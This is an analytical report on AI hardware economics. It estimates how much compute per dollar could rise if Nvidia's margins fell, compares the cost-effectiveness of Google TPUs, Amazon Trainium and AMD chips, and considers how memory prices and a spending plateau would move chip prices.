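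Another commenter estimated the avoidable margin at "at most" 60% of the training system's cost, using an H100 system as an example. Servers cost $33,800 per chip and networking costs $8,200. The commenter added $2,000 for connecting a larger cluster and $5,000 for land, buildings, cooling and power, for a total of $49,000 per chip. If 90% of the server price is margin, removing that margin saves 62% of the total.

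Two of these inputs overstate the saving. A 90% margin on the whole server is higher than the usual estimates for the chip alone, even though the server includes parts that Nvidia has to buy. The $5,000 for land, buildings, cooling and power is only a tenth of the total, while in the gigawatt figures everything outside the computing equipment is about a third. If it were a third here too, the system would cost $66,000 per chip, and removing a 75% margin on the servers would save 38%, for a gain of 1.6x instead of 2.6x. However, the commenter also understated the saving by counting no margin on networking, much of which Nvidia also sells. A 60% saving is defensible as a ceiling for the H100 generation but too high as a forecast for later systems.

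The largest estimate came from a reader who expected a fourfold gain by 2045. At a 75% margin, Nvidia's price is four times its production cost, so the estimate assumes that the margin falls to zero and that chips are the only cost. It could describe compute per dollar spent on chips, but not per dollar spent on data centers. Someone replied that Nvidia's margin is only about 25% of the cost of a data center and won't fall all the way to zero.

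That 25% is a little low. If Nvidia receives 44% of the budget at a 75% margin, its gross profit is 33% of the total, and Bernstein's figure is about 29%. Removing that profit completely would multiply compute per dollar by 1.33 if it is 25% of the budget, 1.41 if it is 29%, and 1.49 if it is 33%.

| Estimate | Nvidia's share of the cost | Margin before and after | Cut in total cost | Gain in compute per dollar | Years of growth at 1.37x |
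|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein | 39% | 70% to 50% | 16% | 1.19x | 0.5 |
| Commenter, lower end | 40% (implied) | 75% to 0% | 30% | 1.4x | 1.1 |
| Commenter, upper end | 80% (implied) | 75% to 0% | 60% | 2.5x | 2.9 |
| Commenter, H100 ceiling | 69% | 90% to 0% | 62% | 2.6x | 3.1 |
| Commenter, fourfold gain | 100% | 75% to 0% | 75% | 4x | 4.4 |

Even the H100 ceiling would shorten the long slowdown only a little. At 1.4x growth a year, the second 2,000-fold increase in training compute would take 22.5 years, and the gain was estimated to save 2.8 of them. The benefit could be smaller still if margins fell before spending levelled off. Companies would then probably build larger systems for the same money, so the gain would add to the rapid growth of the 2020s and do nothing to soften the plateau.

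### How far could the margin fall?

Nvidia could sell chips at cost for a while, but not indefinitely, because a gross margin of zero would leave nothing to pay for designing new chips or maintaining the software that runs on them.

Cutting prices would also reduce Nvidia's gross profit by a larger percentage than its margin. Take a data center budget of $100, of which Nvidia receives $44 at a 75% margin and keeps $33 as gross profit. If the margin falls to 50%, the same budget buys 1.28 times as much compute, including the extra buildings and power equipment it needs, whose prices have not changed. Nvidia then receives $28 and keeps $14, which is 57% less gross profit.

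The remaining $14 might still cover research comfortably. Suppose, for illustration, that research and other overheads cost a tenth of Nvidia's present sales, or $4.40 out of the $100. Nvidia would then break even at a margin of about 22%, and compute per data center dollar would be 1.43 times its present level. A zero margin would give 1.49 times, so the need to fund research reduces the maximum gain only slightly. Lower profits would affect the long-run trend, however, if Nvidia responded by spending less on new designs.

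Few companies would choose to cut prices until they only broke even, so a margin of about 50% is a more realistic floor. Bernstein uses that figure for custom chips, whose suppliers also have to pay for design work but sell to a few large customers with strong bargaining power. If Nvidia's margin fell from its present level to about 50%, each data center dollar would buy 1.2 to 1.3 times as much compute. The floor could be lower if several suppliers end up selling nearly interchangeable chips, but software that runs best on Nvidia's hardware makes them less interchangeable than their specifications suggest.

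Nvidia can also give customers a discount without lowering its reported margin. Patel and colleagues argue that it invests in AI developers instead of cutting prices because a lower gross margin would alarm its shareholders. They estimate that OpenAI has saved about 30% on its Nvidia fleet this way. If that were equivalent to a 30% discount on hardware with a 75% margin, Nvidia's effective margin would be about 64%, and OpenAI would already have a good part of the gain from a lower margin. But Nvidia receives shares for its money, so only the amount it overpays for them is a discount. If it pays what the shares are worth, OpenAI has raised capital that it could have spent on any supplier's chips, and compute has not become cheaper.

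### Margins elsewhere in the supply chain

The $6,400 cost of making a B200 includes the profits of TSMC and the memory makers, so it could fall too, but those profits are small compared with Nvidia's margin. Bernstein estimates that chip foundries such as TSMC, memory makers and chip-equipment makers each receive about 3 to 4% of the cost of a data center. If foundries and memory makers halved their prices and Nvidia passed on the savings dollar for dollar, the cost of a data center would fall by 3 to 4%.

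The effect would be larger if Nvidia kept its margin at 75%. Its price would then be four times its cost, so each dollar saved on components would take four dollars off the price, and the data center could become up to 12 to 16% cheaper. Each dollar added to component costs would likewise raise the price by four dollars. A halving looks unlikely while demand for memory is growing so quickly. AI chip designers spent about $22 billion on components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI attributes roughly $20 billion of the increase to HBM.

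Developers that rent their chips also pay a margin to the cloud company. Patel and colleagues estimate that Google can own and run its latest custom chip for about 44% less than a GB200 server, while customers who rent it pay up to about 30% less than the GB200's cost. Google therefore keeps at least a fifth of the rent. They find that cloud companies renting out Nvidia chips mostly earn lower margins, because many of them offer nearly the same product. Competition among these companies could still lower rents a little, but developers that build their own data centers already avoid this margin.

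## Do custom chips and rival suppliers already sell compute for less?

Google and Amazon get their own AI chips for a fraction of what Nvidia charges. On paper, these chips provide several times as much computing speed per dollar as Nvidia's H100. The saving is smaller for an outside customer running a real model. In a 2026 test with settings that suited Google, its chips did about 1.2 to 1.5 times as much work per dollar as Nvidia's. Google and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, already have much of this gain, while other developers could still get some of it.

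### What replaces Nvidia's margin

A custom chip is one that a large user designs, or helps design, for its own work, such as Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) or Amazon's Trainium. A company that orders its own chips avoids Nvidia's margin of about 75% but takes on other costs.

One of these is the margin of Broadcom, a US chip company that designs the TPU with Google and supplies the finished chips. Patel and colleagues describe this margin as high, but Broadcom earns it mainly on the chip, while Nvidia earns its margin on the whole system. For the eighth-generation TPU, Google planned one version with Broadcom and another with the Taiwanese company MediaTek, according to The Decoder's *The mere existence of Google TPUs reportedly saved OpenAI 30% on Nvidia*. Having two partners should help Google bargain.

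The user also has to pay its own chip designers, no matter how few chips it makes. Suppose a design program costs $2 billion and produces a chip that matches Nvidia's B200 in speed and production cost. If the partner takes a 50% margin, each chip costs the user $12,800 before design costs, about $22,000 less than a B200 at $35,000. The program pays for itself after about 90,000 chips. Spread over a million chips, the design cost is only $2,000 per chip, so custom chips make sense mainly for the largest buyers.

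The cost of switching software is harder to estimate. Most AI developers build on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and code that runs well on a GPU can run badly on a TPU. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reports that the latest TPUs multiply numbers in blocks 256 wide, but the language model Llama 3 8B does part of its work in pieces 128 wide, so that part can use at most half of the circuit. Developers designing a new model can choose dimensions that fit the chip, but those running an existing model have to write special code or leave part of the circuit unused.

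Small customers can lose the whole saving this way. In late 2025, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis found that an earlier TPU, the v6e, delivered a fifth as much per dollar as Nvidia's GPUs. Patel and colleagues objected that the public software was only a few months old and that no major customer paid anywhere near the list price of $2.70 per chip-hour. Both objections hold for a company like Anthropic, which has former Google compiler engineers and orders hundreds of thousands of chips. A customer without those advantages would have seen results closer to the benchmark.

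### From chip prices to the cost of running a model

Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, Google's v6e delivered 5.9 times as much peak performance per chip dollar as an Nvidia H100. Amazon's Trainium2 delivered 4.4 times as much as the H100, and Nvidia's GB300 2.3 times. Compared with the GB300, the v6e delivered 2.5 times as much per dollar and Trainium2 1.9 times. The performance measure, TPP, counts the GB300's fast 4-bit arithmetic. In 8-bit or 16-bit work, the v6e's lead over the GB300 would be about 3.8x.

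Epoch AI prices both custom chips at procurement cost, which makes them look cheaper. Patel and colleagues put the v6e's speed close to the H100's, which implies a cost of only about $4,400 per chip. But some of the saving comes from leaving out expensive high-bandwidth memory, since the v6e has two stacks and the H100 has five.

The comparison is closer for total cost of ownership, which covers servers, networking, buildings and power as well as the chip. Patel and colleagues estimate that the newer TPUv7 (Ironwood) costs Google 44% less than Nvidia's GB200 on this measure, and costs renters up to 30% less. Its peak speed is about 10% lower, so each dollar buys Google about 1.6 times as much peak performance (0.9 / 0.56) and a renter up to 1.3 times as much.

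The Decoder gives a larger saving for outside customers, 30 to 50% per effective unit of compute, because Patel and colleagues also expect TPUs to achieve higher utilization. They assume that Anthropic uses 40% of a TPU's peak speed, compared with a typical 30% on the GB300, and conclude that it pays 52% less per useful operation. They also calculate that the two chips would cost Anthropic the same per useful operation if it reached only 19% on the TPU. At 30% on both, the TPU would therefore cost 19/30, or 63%, as much. The price difference alone gives about 1.6x as much compute per dollar as the GB300, and the assumed utilization raises this to 2.1x.

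Patel and colleagues expect the difference because Nvidia advertises peak speeds that its chips can't sustain within their power limits. Even tests designed for maximum throughput reached only 70 to 80% of the advertised peak on Blackwell. But the 40% is an assumption about Anthropic, not a measurement. Counting higher utilization as a separate gain would also count part of this gain twice.

In September 2026, Ibarra and colleagues measured performance on inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. They used the open-weight model Qwen3.5 397B in an 8-bit format (FP8), and each request had about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of input and 1,000 of output. At an output speed of 100 tokens per second for each user, a million tokens cost $0.181 on the TPUv7, $0.222 on the B200 and $0.276 on the B300. The TPU delivered 1.2 times as many tokens per dollar as the B200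 and 1.5 times as many as the B300.

The saving came entirely from cheaper hardware. Based on these figures and SemiAnalysis' hourly costs, the TPU produced about 14% fewer tokens per second than the B200 but cost about 30% less per hour. At a slower speed of 20 tokens per second per user, the TPU produced 5% more tokens than the B200, and its advantage in tokens per dollar grew to 1.5x.

Other settings favored Nvidia. The TPUv7 has no native 4-bit arithmetic, so Nvidia's chips remain cheaper for customers who accept the small loss of quality from 4-bit numbers. The B200 was also slightly cheaper when the median response took around 30 seconds. In a separate comparison, Nvidia's GB300 rack used some chips to process the prompt and others to generate the answer, a method that the public TPU software did not yet fully support. The rack delivered about 30% more per dollar than the TPU at medium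 response times. Ibarra and colleagues expect Google's software to close that gap within months. But Google's engineers had spent hundreds of hours tuning the TPU for this first model, so customers with a different model might see a smaller gain until someone tunes the TPU for it.

| Chips compared | What the dollar pays for | Who pays | Gain over Nvidia per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v6e and H100 | Chip, at peak speed | Google | 5.9x |
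| TPU v6e and GB300 | Chip, at peak speed | Google | 2.5x |
| TPUv7 and GB200 | Complete system, at peak speed | Google | 1.6x |
| TPUv7 and GB200 | Complete system, at peak speed | Renter | 1.3x |
| TPUv7 and B200 | Complete system, running Qwen3.5 at 100 tokens per second | Buyer | 1.2x |
| TPUv7 and B300 | Complete system, running Qwen3.5 at 100 tokens per second | Buyer | 1.5x |

Much of the fall from 5.9x comes from replacing the H100 with a newer Nvidia chip in the comparison. Most of the rest comes from costs that a cheaper chip doesn't reduce. If chips are half the cost of a data center and a rival's chips deliver 2.5 times as much computing speed per dollar, the same speed costs 0.5 + 0.5/2.5, or 0.7 times as much, for a gain of 1.4x. Outside customers also pay the chip designer's margin. The rows cover two generations of TPU, so the steps can't be separated exactly.

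Training relies more on arithmetic than inference does, so the ratios may differ. According to ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое*, Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, told investors that Google offers 2.7 times better prices for training. He was promoting the product and didn't say what he was comparing it with. Google trained Gemini 3 entirely on TPUs, which is better evidence that they suit training.

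### How much of the saving does Google keep?

SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* distinguishes what a chip costs the company that designed it from what it costs a customer. A TPUv7 costs Google about $1.03 per chip-hour. At the slower test speed, the TPU delivered 76.7% more tokens per dollar than the B200 with the TPU priced at Google's cost, and 50.4% more with it priced at the customer's. The customer's cost is therefore about 1.17 times Google's (1.767 / 1.504), or about $1.21 per chip-hour.

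In the test at 100 tokens per second, Google would pay about $0.154 per million tokens on its TPU, compared with $0.181 for a TPU customer and $0.222 on a B200. The customer gets about 60% of the $0.068 saving over the B200, and Google keeps 40%. If Google sold at cost, the customer would get 1.4x as many tokens per dollar as on a B200, up from 1.2x.

Anthropic's 2025 order offers a rough check. Patel and colleagues estimate that Anthropic agreed to buy 400,000 TPUs in finished racks for about $10 billion, or $25,000 each. Over five years of continuous use, that is about $0.57 an hour. If the $0.18 difference between the two hourly costs is all profit on hardware, the profit is 32% of the price. According to ServerNews, Morgan Stanley estimated a similar gross margin on TPU sales, 30%, in August 2026. The match is partly luck, because the calculation ignores financing and the prices come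 from different years.

Renting TPUs costs more than buying them. Anthropic also agreed to rent 600,000 TPUs for an estimated $42 billion, or $70,000 each, which pays for almost exactly five years at $1.60 an hour. The rent includes the use of Google's data centers and Google's profit on running them.

### Did the threat of buying TPUs save OpenAI 30%?

The 30% saving that Patel and colleagues attribute to Nvidia's investment in OpenAI came before OpenAI had used any TPUs. In their account, Nvidia feared losing OpenAI to Google. The Decoder instead described the saving as a discount OpenAI negotiated by threatening to switch.

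A 30% price cut would let OpenAI buy 1.43 times as many chips with the same money. If OpenAI instead bought $100 of hardware and Nvidia paid $30 for OpenAI shares worth $20, the discount would be $10, and OpenAI would get 1.11 times as many chips for the same money. The other $20 adds to OpenAI's budget, so it counts as hardware spending, not as a gain in FLOP/s per dollar.

The TPU's role is also uncertain. Nvidia might have invested in OpenAI even without a rival, to secure future orders or because it expected the shares to rise. It has also invested in cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius. Patel and colleagues see those investments as another way to keep customers away from competing chips, which would fit their account of OpenAI. The threat of switching probably strengthened OpenAI's position, but the 30% comes from SemiAnalysis' cost model and is not good evidence that Nvidia's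 prices had fallen by that much.

### AMD and Amazon in 2026

AMD, like Nvidia, sells GPUs to anyone, and it charges less. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 744B · Performance per Dollar* puts the hourly cost of AMD's MI355X at $1.50 for a large cloud company that owns the chips, compared with $1.73 for Nvidia's B200 and $2.31 for its GB300. Yet AMD's chips often cost more per token. When the open-weight model GLM 5.3 runs in a 4-bit format at 141 tokens per second for each user, a million tokens cost $0.22 on the MI355X and $0.06 on the B200.

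Software explains much of the cost gap between AMD and Nvidia. In SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX*, Nvidia was up to five times cheaper at 150 tokens per second with the open-source program SGLang. Even free AMD chips would not have closed that gap, since customers would still pay for power, buildings and the rest of the system. SemiAnalysis also reported that the MI355X beat the GB300 at some speeds with AMD's own program, ATOM.

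Nvidia and AMD also disagree about which settings are fair. Hardwareluxx's *GTC 2026* reports that Nvidia promoted its costs using 4-bit numbers and a technique that predicts several tokens at once. AMD replied that its chip was much cheaper than Nvidia's GB300 when both used 8-bit numbers without that technique. Both could be right, because a customer's saving depends on the format it needs. A lower hourly price for AMD's hardware therefore doesn't reliably mean cheaper compute.

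Amazon has stronger results. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, November 2026) reports that on AgentX, a benchmark that replays recorded sessions of AI coding agents, Trainium3 delivered more per dollar than every other chip tested except Vera Rubin, Nvidia's generation after Blackwell. Trainium3 delivered up to 2.28 times as much per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026), but its lead in one setup was only 4%, and the GB300 produced its first token sooner.

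*Собственный ИИ-ускоритель Amazon Trainium3 обошёл Nvidia по экономике генерации токенов* (2026), a Russian article on SemiAnalysis' estimates, supports a figure between these extremes. A company selling GLM 5.3 at its developer's published price would earn a margin of 73.5% on Amazon's Trainium3 and 53% on Nvidia's GB300. Costs would therefore take 26.5% of revenue on Trainium3 and 47% on the GB300, so Trainium3 would deliver about 1.8 times as many tokens per dollar. This assumes customers use 60% of the capacity and each receives 135 tokens per second.

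This saving might not carry over to training, according to the same article, because Trainium3's price advantage is in memory bandwidth, not arithmetic. Trainium3 has about 60% of the GB300's memory bandwidth at 30% of its total cost, or twice as much bandwidth per dollar. Bandwidth limits how fast a chip can generate an answer, because the chip must repeatedly read the model's weights from memory. In 4-bit arithmetic, Trainium3 has only 17% of the GB300's speed, or 0.57 times as much per dollar.

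A developer training in 8-bit numbers could still save money. If Trainium3 does 8-bit arithmetic as fast as 4-bit, it has about half the GB300's 8-bit speed. At 30% of the cost, it would then provide 1.7 times as much 8-bit compute per dollar. But EconoTimes gives a cost of $1.05 per Trainium3 chip. If that is an hourly cost, it is 45% of SemiAnalysis' figure for the GB300, and Trainium3 would provide only 1.1 times as much 8-bit compute per dollar.

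Training software was also less ready than inference software. Chen and Patel (2026), in *Amazon’s Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King*, found it much improved but far less mature than CUDA, and ran into several bugs. Researchers change their models often, so they need software that supports many operations. Anthropic already uses Trainium2 and Trainium3 to serve customers and to run part of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model generates attempts at tasks and learns from the results. Generating the attempts is inference, so Amazon's advantage in memory bandwidth applies there too.

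### Which developers have already taken the gain?

Google has taken more of this one-time gain than any other company. It pays its own internal cost for TPUs and has built its models and software around them for years. If Nvidia cut its prices, Google would gain only on the Nvidia chips it still buys.

Anthropic has also captured a large part of this gain. It committed to more than one million TPUs, which Ibarra and colleagues say it uses mainly for training, and it also uses Amazon's chips. It could still gain more if Google or Amazon accepted a lower margin, or if it bought more chips instead of renting them.

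Amazon has its own chips but still buys many of Nvidia's. Goldstuck reports in *AWS re:Invent* that Amazon's cloud division plans to install another two million Nvidia GPUs over the next two years. Many of its cloud customers have software written for CUDA, so Amazon can't pass on the full saving just by making more Trainium chips.

OpenAI had achieved less of the gain by late 2025. It had not yet deployed TPUs, and Nvidia's investment had given it a discount of uncertain size. It has since developed its own chip, Jalapeño, which Chen and colleagues include in their benchmark. Jalapeño could save OpenAI about as much as Google's chips save Google if OpenAI makes enough of them to spread the design cost. Microsoft could also gain, since it rents out mostly Nvidia hardware and Patel and colleagues described its own chip program as struggling.

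Meta has begun to diversify its chip suppliers and is a customer for Google's TPUs, along with Apple and Oracle, according to The Straits Times' *Google escalates Nvidia rivalry with specialised versions of AI chips*. Switching has become easier because Google released software in October 2026 that runs code written in PyTorch, the most common AI programming framework, directly on TPUs, according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Expands AI Hardware Push With 2 New TPU Chips*.

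Supply may limit the switch more than software does. Google first delivered TPUs to customers' own data centers in the second quarter of 2026, and Network World's *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* reports that it still keeps most of them for its own use or its cloud. The Straits Times gives an estimate of $12 billion for direct TPU sales in 2026. By comparison, buyers spent $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025. Bloomberg Intelligence expects sales to exceed $135 billion by 2028, assuming demand stays strong. Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026) report in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* that Amazon plans to sell Trainium3 to outside buyers in 2027, and they see Nvidia's high markups as Amazon's opportunity.

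If a developer that still uses only Nvidia's chips gained 1.2x to 1.5x in compute per dollar by switching, that would equal 0.6 to 1.3 years of growth at 1.37x a year. This gain overlaps with the gain from a lower Nvidia margin, which would do little for a developer that had already moved to TPUs. It also lasts only while custom chips keep pace with Nvidia's. Amazon's cloud division says its Vera Rubin servers have nearly twice the training performance of the GB300 generation. According to The Decoder, SemiAnalysis warns that Rubin systems could become cheaper to use than Google's next TPUs, even for Google.

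## Which way are chip prices moving, and what would flat spending do to them?

In late 2026, Nvidia expected its gross margin to fall even as it raised prices, because memory had become so expensive. Flat spending would probably end the memory shortage. Judging by past slumps, memory prices and chip rental rates would then fall quickly, but Nvidia's own prices would not fall much unless customers could switch to rivals.

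### Nvidia's margin since 2023

NVIDIA reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter ending October 25, 2026. It expects 71–72% in the next quarter and 72–73% in fiscal 2028, which starts in late January 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The table also includes earlier figures from NVIDIA (2025) and from Morningstar's *Nvidia earnings predictably outstanding results; strong forward guidance*.

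| Period | Revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter to October 2023 | $18.1 billion | 75% (adjusted) |
| Quarter to October 2024 | $35.1 billion | 74.6% |
| Quarter to October 2025 | $57.0 billion | 73.4% |
| Quarter to July 2026 | $96.2 billion | 75.0% |
| Quarter to October 2026 | $115.8 billion | 74.8% |
| Quarter to January 2027 (forecast) | About $130 billion | 71–72% |
| Fiscal 2028 (forecast) | 75% above fiscal 2027 | 72–73% |

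Nvidia's revenue grew more than sixfold in three years while Google and Amazon expanded their own chip programs, and its margin ended where it began. Separate estimates for the H100 and B200 suggest a fall in margin, but the company-wide figures do not show one. So by late 2026, buyers had received almost none of the possible gain from a lower margin, apart from any discounts hidden in Nvidia's investments.

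The forecasts may be slightly too low. In August 2026, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, predicted 74% for the October quarter, give or take half a point, and the result was above that range.

### A lower margin without a lower price

A margin can fall because a company cuts its prices or because its costs go up. A chip that costs $25 to make and sells for $100 has a margin of 75%. If the cost rises to $28 and the price stays the same, the margin falls to 72% and the buyer gains nothing. If the cost stays at $25, a 72% margin means a price of $89.30, about 11% lower, and the buyer gets 12% more chips per dollar. Nvidia receives 44% of a data center's cost in the earlier estimate, so this price cut would give 5% more compute per data center dollar, or about two months of growth at 1.37x a year.

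Nvidia's forecast reflects rising costs. On the August call, transcribed in FactSet's *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress blamed "extreme pricing conditions in memory" and said that price increases would take effect in the first quarter of fiscal 2028. In November, she explained that Nvidia was absorbing the higher costs until then to honor existing orders. Customers therefore neither gain nor lose from the first part of the margin decline, but they pay more once the price increases take effect.

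Nvidia's margin has fallen before without benefiting buyers. The company reports that its adjusted margin fell from 75.5% in fiscal 2025 to 71.3% in fiscal 2026. About half of that fall came from a $4.5 billion charge after new US export rules stopped it from selling its H20 chips to China.

Nvidia has not disclosed how much it will raise prices or on which products, but its margin forecasts limit the possibilities. A fall from 74.8% to 71.5% means the cost of each $100 of sales rises from $25.20 to $28.50, or 13%. If Nvidia then added only the extra $3.30 to its price, its margin would be 72.4%, in the middle of the range it forecasts for fiscal 2028. The forecast is therefore consistent with Nvidia passing on the extra cost dollar for dollar, if costs stop rising.

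But Kress expects memory prices to rise further. If they do, Nvidia can keep a 72.5% margin only by raising its chip prices by more than the extra cost. The table shows how that would affect a buyer at three possible production costs.

| Production cost of hardware that sold for $100 in October 2026 | Price at a 72.5% margin | Compute per data center dollar | Growth lost, at 1.37x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
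| $28.50 | $104 | 0.98x | Under 1 month |
| $32 | $116 | 0.93x | 3 months |
| $36 | $131 | 0.88x | 5 months |

In the last row, costs rise by about $11 and the price by $31. If Nvidia passed on only the extra cost, the price would be $111 and the margin 67.5%. NDTV Profit (2026) notes that the forecast recovery depends on customers accepting the price increases without buying less. They probably will while chips are scarce. In November, Kress avoided a direct answer when asked whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to defend its market share against custom chips.

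These prices are for unchanged hardware. Nvidia is also moving customers to a new generation, Vera Rubin, which costs more per system but does more work. Kress said that Nvidia's potential revenue per gigawatt of data center capacity had grown from about $18 billion with the H100's generation to $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Vera Rubin. A gigawatt of newer chips performs far more operations, so compute doesn't become more expensive, but Nvidia's share of the bill rises. If everything else at a site still costs $28 billion per gigawatt, as in the earlier $50 billion estimate, a customer who buys the full Rubin package pays Nvidia 59% of the total instead of 44%. Cutting a 75% margin to 50% would then give 1.42x as much compute per data center dollar, up from 1.28x. For the same reason, a price increase would reduce compute per dollar by more.

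### How severe is the memory squeeze?

Nvidia doesn't publish what it pays for memory, but the 13% rise in costs allows a rough estimate of the increase. Memory makes up about half the production cost of a B200 and probably a smaller share of Nvidia's total costs, which include servers and networking. If the share is between a third and a half and memory caused the whole increase, Nvidia's memory bill per unit of sales will rise by 26 to 39% in a single quarter. That bill includes memory bought under earlier contracts at lower prices, so the price of newly ordered memory may be rising faster. But new chip generations often cost more to make at first, so Vera Rubin could account for some of the increase.

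According to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025), Nvidia's Kress already saw input costs rising in November 2025 but still aimed to hold the margin in the mid-seventies. Nine months later, she said that memory prices had risen more than the company expected.

Nvidia has responded by reserving supply years ahead. Its commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. Tom's Hardware reports that multiyear memory agreements account for most of the latest increase. Of the $390 billion, $69 billion falls due by late January 2027, $203 billion in fiscal 2028, $92 billion in fiscal 2029 and $26 billion later.

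Nvidia has committed to $203 billion of purchases, almost exactly what its sales forecast for fiscal 2028 requires, more than a year before the end of the period. Its revenue for fiscal 2027 should be about $424 billion, based on three reported quarters and its forecast for the fourth. Growth of 75% would bring that to about $741 billion in fiscal 2028, and at a margin of 72.5%, the goods sold that year would cost $204 billion. The comparison is only approximate, because some purchases go into stock for later years. In the quarter to January 2027, the $69 billion of commitments is nearly twice the likely cost of the goods Nvidia will sell.

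These commitments secure supply but not necessarily a low price, because a contract can fix the quantity and let the price follow the market. If Nvidia has fixed memory prices near their peak, its costs will stay high after memory gets cheaper elsewhere, and its customers may keep paying high prices too.

### Would cheaper memory be a new gain?

If memory prices later fell back, someone measuring from 2027 would see compute per dollar jump. In the middle row of the price table, Nvidia hardware would drop from $116 to $100, and each data center dollar would buy 7% more compute. But this gain would only reverse the 7% loss from the earlier price increase.

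Whether the fall counts as a gain therefore depends on where the forecast starts. The long-run trend of 1.3x to 1.4x a year comes from prices before the worst of the squeeze. If a forecast continues this trend from 2025, the squeeze is a temporary loss, and its end returns compute per dollar to the trend. A forecast that starts from 2027 prices can count the recovery as a gain, but it must also start from the lower compute per dollar at those prices. Adding the recovery to a trend that ignores the loss would overstate compute per dollar by up to five months of growth, based on the highest cost in the table.

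Memory prices would have to fall below their earlier level to produce a new one-time gain, and that gain would be small, because memory makers receive about 3 to 4% of a data center's cost in Bernstein's breakdown. Buyers would benefit only if Nvidia passed the saving on. If it kept its higher prices as costs fell, its margin would rise again.

### Scarcity and market power

High profits can come from scarcity or from market power, and flat spending would affect the two differently. When buyers want more chips than suppliers can make, they bid up the price, but the extra profit disappears once supply catches up. A company with market power can charge well above cost even after it makes enough chips to meet demand, because customers lack a good alternative.

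Chips were scarce in 2026. Kress said in August that customers' forecasts implied Nvidia's revenue would double in fiscal 2028, but that limited supply would hold growth to about 70%. Nvidia could therefore meet about 85% of that demand. She expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least January 2028, when that fiscal year ends. She also expected the five largest cloud companies to raise capital spending from nearly $800 billion in 2026 to $1.3 trillion in 2027.

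If spending instead stayed flat in fiscal 2028, the shortage would quickly become a surplus. At the same margin, revenue of $424 billion would use about $117 billion of components and manufacturing, leaving $86 billion of the year's commitments unused. If Nvidia still sold everything it had planned to make and customers spent the same $424 billion, prices would have to fall by 43%, and Nvidia would still earn a margin of about 52%.

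But customers with a fixed budget for whole data centers would also have to house and power the additional systems. To fit 75% more systems into the same total budget, Nvidia would have to cut prices by 97% if it receives 44% of the data center's cost, or by 73% if it receives 59%, as with Rubin. A 73% cut would bring prices down to roughly the cost of production, and a 97% cut would bring them far below it. It would help that some customers could put new chips into old buildings, but Nvidia would probably still have to make less than it planned.

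A fixed budget also gives a supplier little reason to cut prices. Let o be the cost of everything else in a system, p Nvidia's price, c its production cost and B the total budget. Customers buy B/(o + p) systems, so

Nvidia's gross profit = B × (p − c) / (o + p)

Nvidia's total profit rises with the price p, because a lower price never sells enough extra systems to make up for the smaller profit on each one. Real customers would spend less or go elsewhere if Nvidia charged too much, and in a plateau the threat of losing those sales would do more to bring prices down than the surplus itself. Rivals can win those customers only if they have chips to sell, which is difficult while everyone is competing for the same memory and manufacturing capacity. A plateau would free some of that capacity.

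Nvidia's response would depend partly on its supply contracts. In the earlier example of a $100 data center budget, Nvidia receives $44, and halving its prices cuts its gross profit from $33 to $14. If rivals threatened to take half its sales, Nvidia would do better to keep its old price and lose those sales, which would leave it $16.50 of profit. But if Nvidia has to pay for the components anyway, it would compare revenue instead, which is $22 if it gives up half its sales and $28 if it halves its prices and keeps all its sales. The $390 billion of commitments could therefore make Nvidia more willing to cut prices in a slump.

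### What happened when earlier shortages ended

Scarcity profit has been disappearing from chip rental prices. An hour on an H100 typically cost $4 or more in 2023, and by late 2024 many cloud companies offered one for around $2. Most of the fall came before Blackwell chips shipped in large numbers, so extra supply was probably a bigger cause than competition from better chips. The purchase price fell much less, by about 13% from 2023 to 2025 on Epoch AI's estimates, and Nvidia's adjusted margin was 75.5% in fiscal 2025, which covers most of 2024. Nvidia kept its margin while rental companies lost their scarcity profit, which suggests that most of that margin comes from market power.

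By November 2025 the rental market had tightened again, and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said cloud GPUs were sold out. In August 2026, Kress said every cloud company Nvidia supplied was fully using its chips. With no idle chips, cloud companies had little reason to lower rents further.

Nvidia's gross margin fell in two earlier slumps. In 2018, cryptocurrency miners stopped buying graphics cards, and the margin dropped from about 64% to 55% within a year. By late 2019 it was back above 63%. In 2022, demand from miners and gamers fell at the same time, and the margin dropped from 65.5% to 43.5% in one quarter. Most of that drop came from a charge of about $1.3 billion for unsold stock and related costs. Without it, the margin would have been about 63%.

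Buyers still benefited in 2022, because resellers could no longer sell graphics cards for far more than the list price. Yet Nvidia launched its next generation of cards that autumn at higher list prices. The RTX 4080 cost $1,199, compared with $699 for the RTX 3080 two years earlier. The 4080 was faster, but Nvidia could hardly have raised the price that much, with unsold stock still in the shops, if it had lost its market power.

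Memory makers had a much worse slump in 2023. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron sell nearly interchangeable products, so when demand for phones and computers fell, prices dropped until all three were losing money on memory. Micron's gross margin for the fiscal year was negative. The three companies then cut production, and prices began to recover before the end of the year.

Memory and rented chips are therefore the most likely to get cheaper soon after spending levels off. Nvidia's hardware is less interchangeable, so its price would probably fall later and by less. The comparison is imperfect, though, because each of these slumps ended when demand grew again, and a plateau might last much longer. That would give Nvidia's rivals time to improve their software and its customers time to switch.

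### How long would lower prices last?

Suppliers can stop prices from falling further by making less, as the memory companies did in 2023. Because there are only three large suppliers, each can expect the others to cut back too. They also postpone new factories in a slump, which can cause the next shortage. A developer that happened to buy when prices were lowest would get more compute for its money, but its average price over a decade might hardly change.

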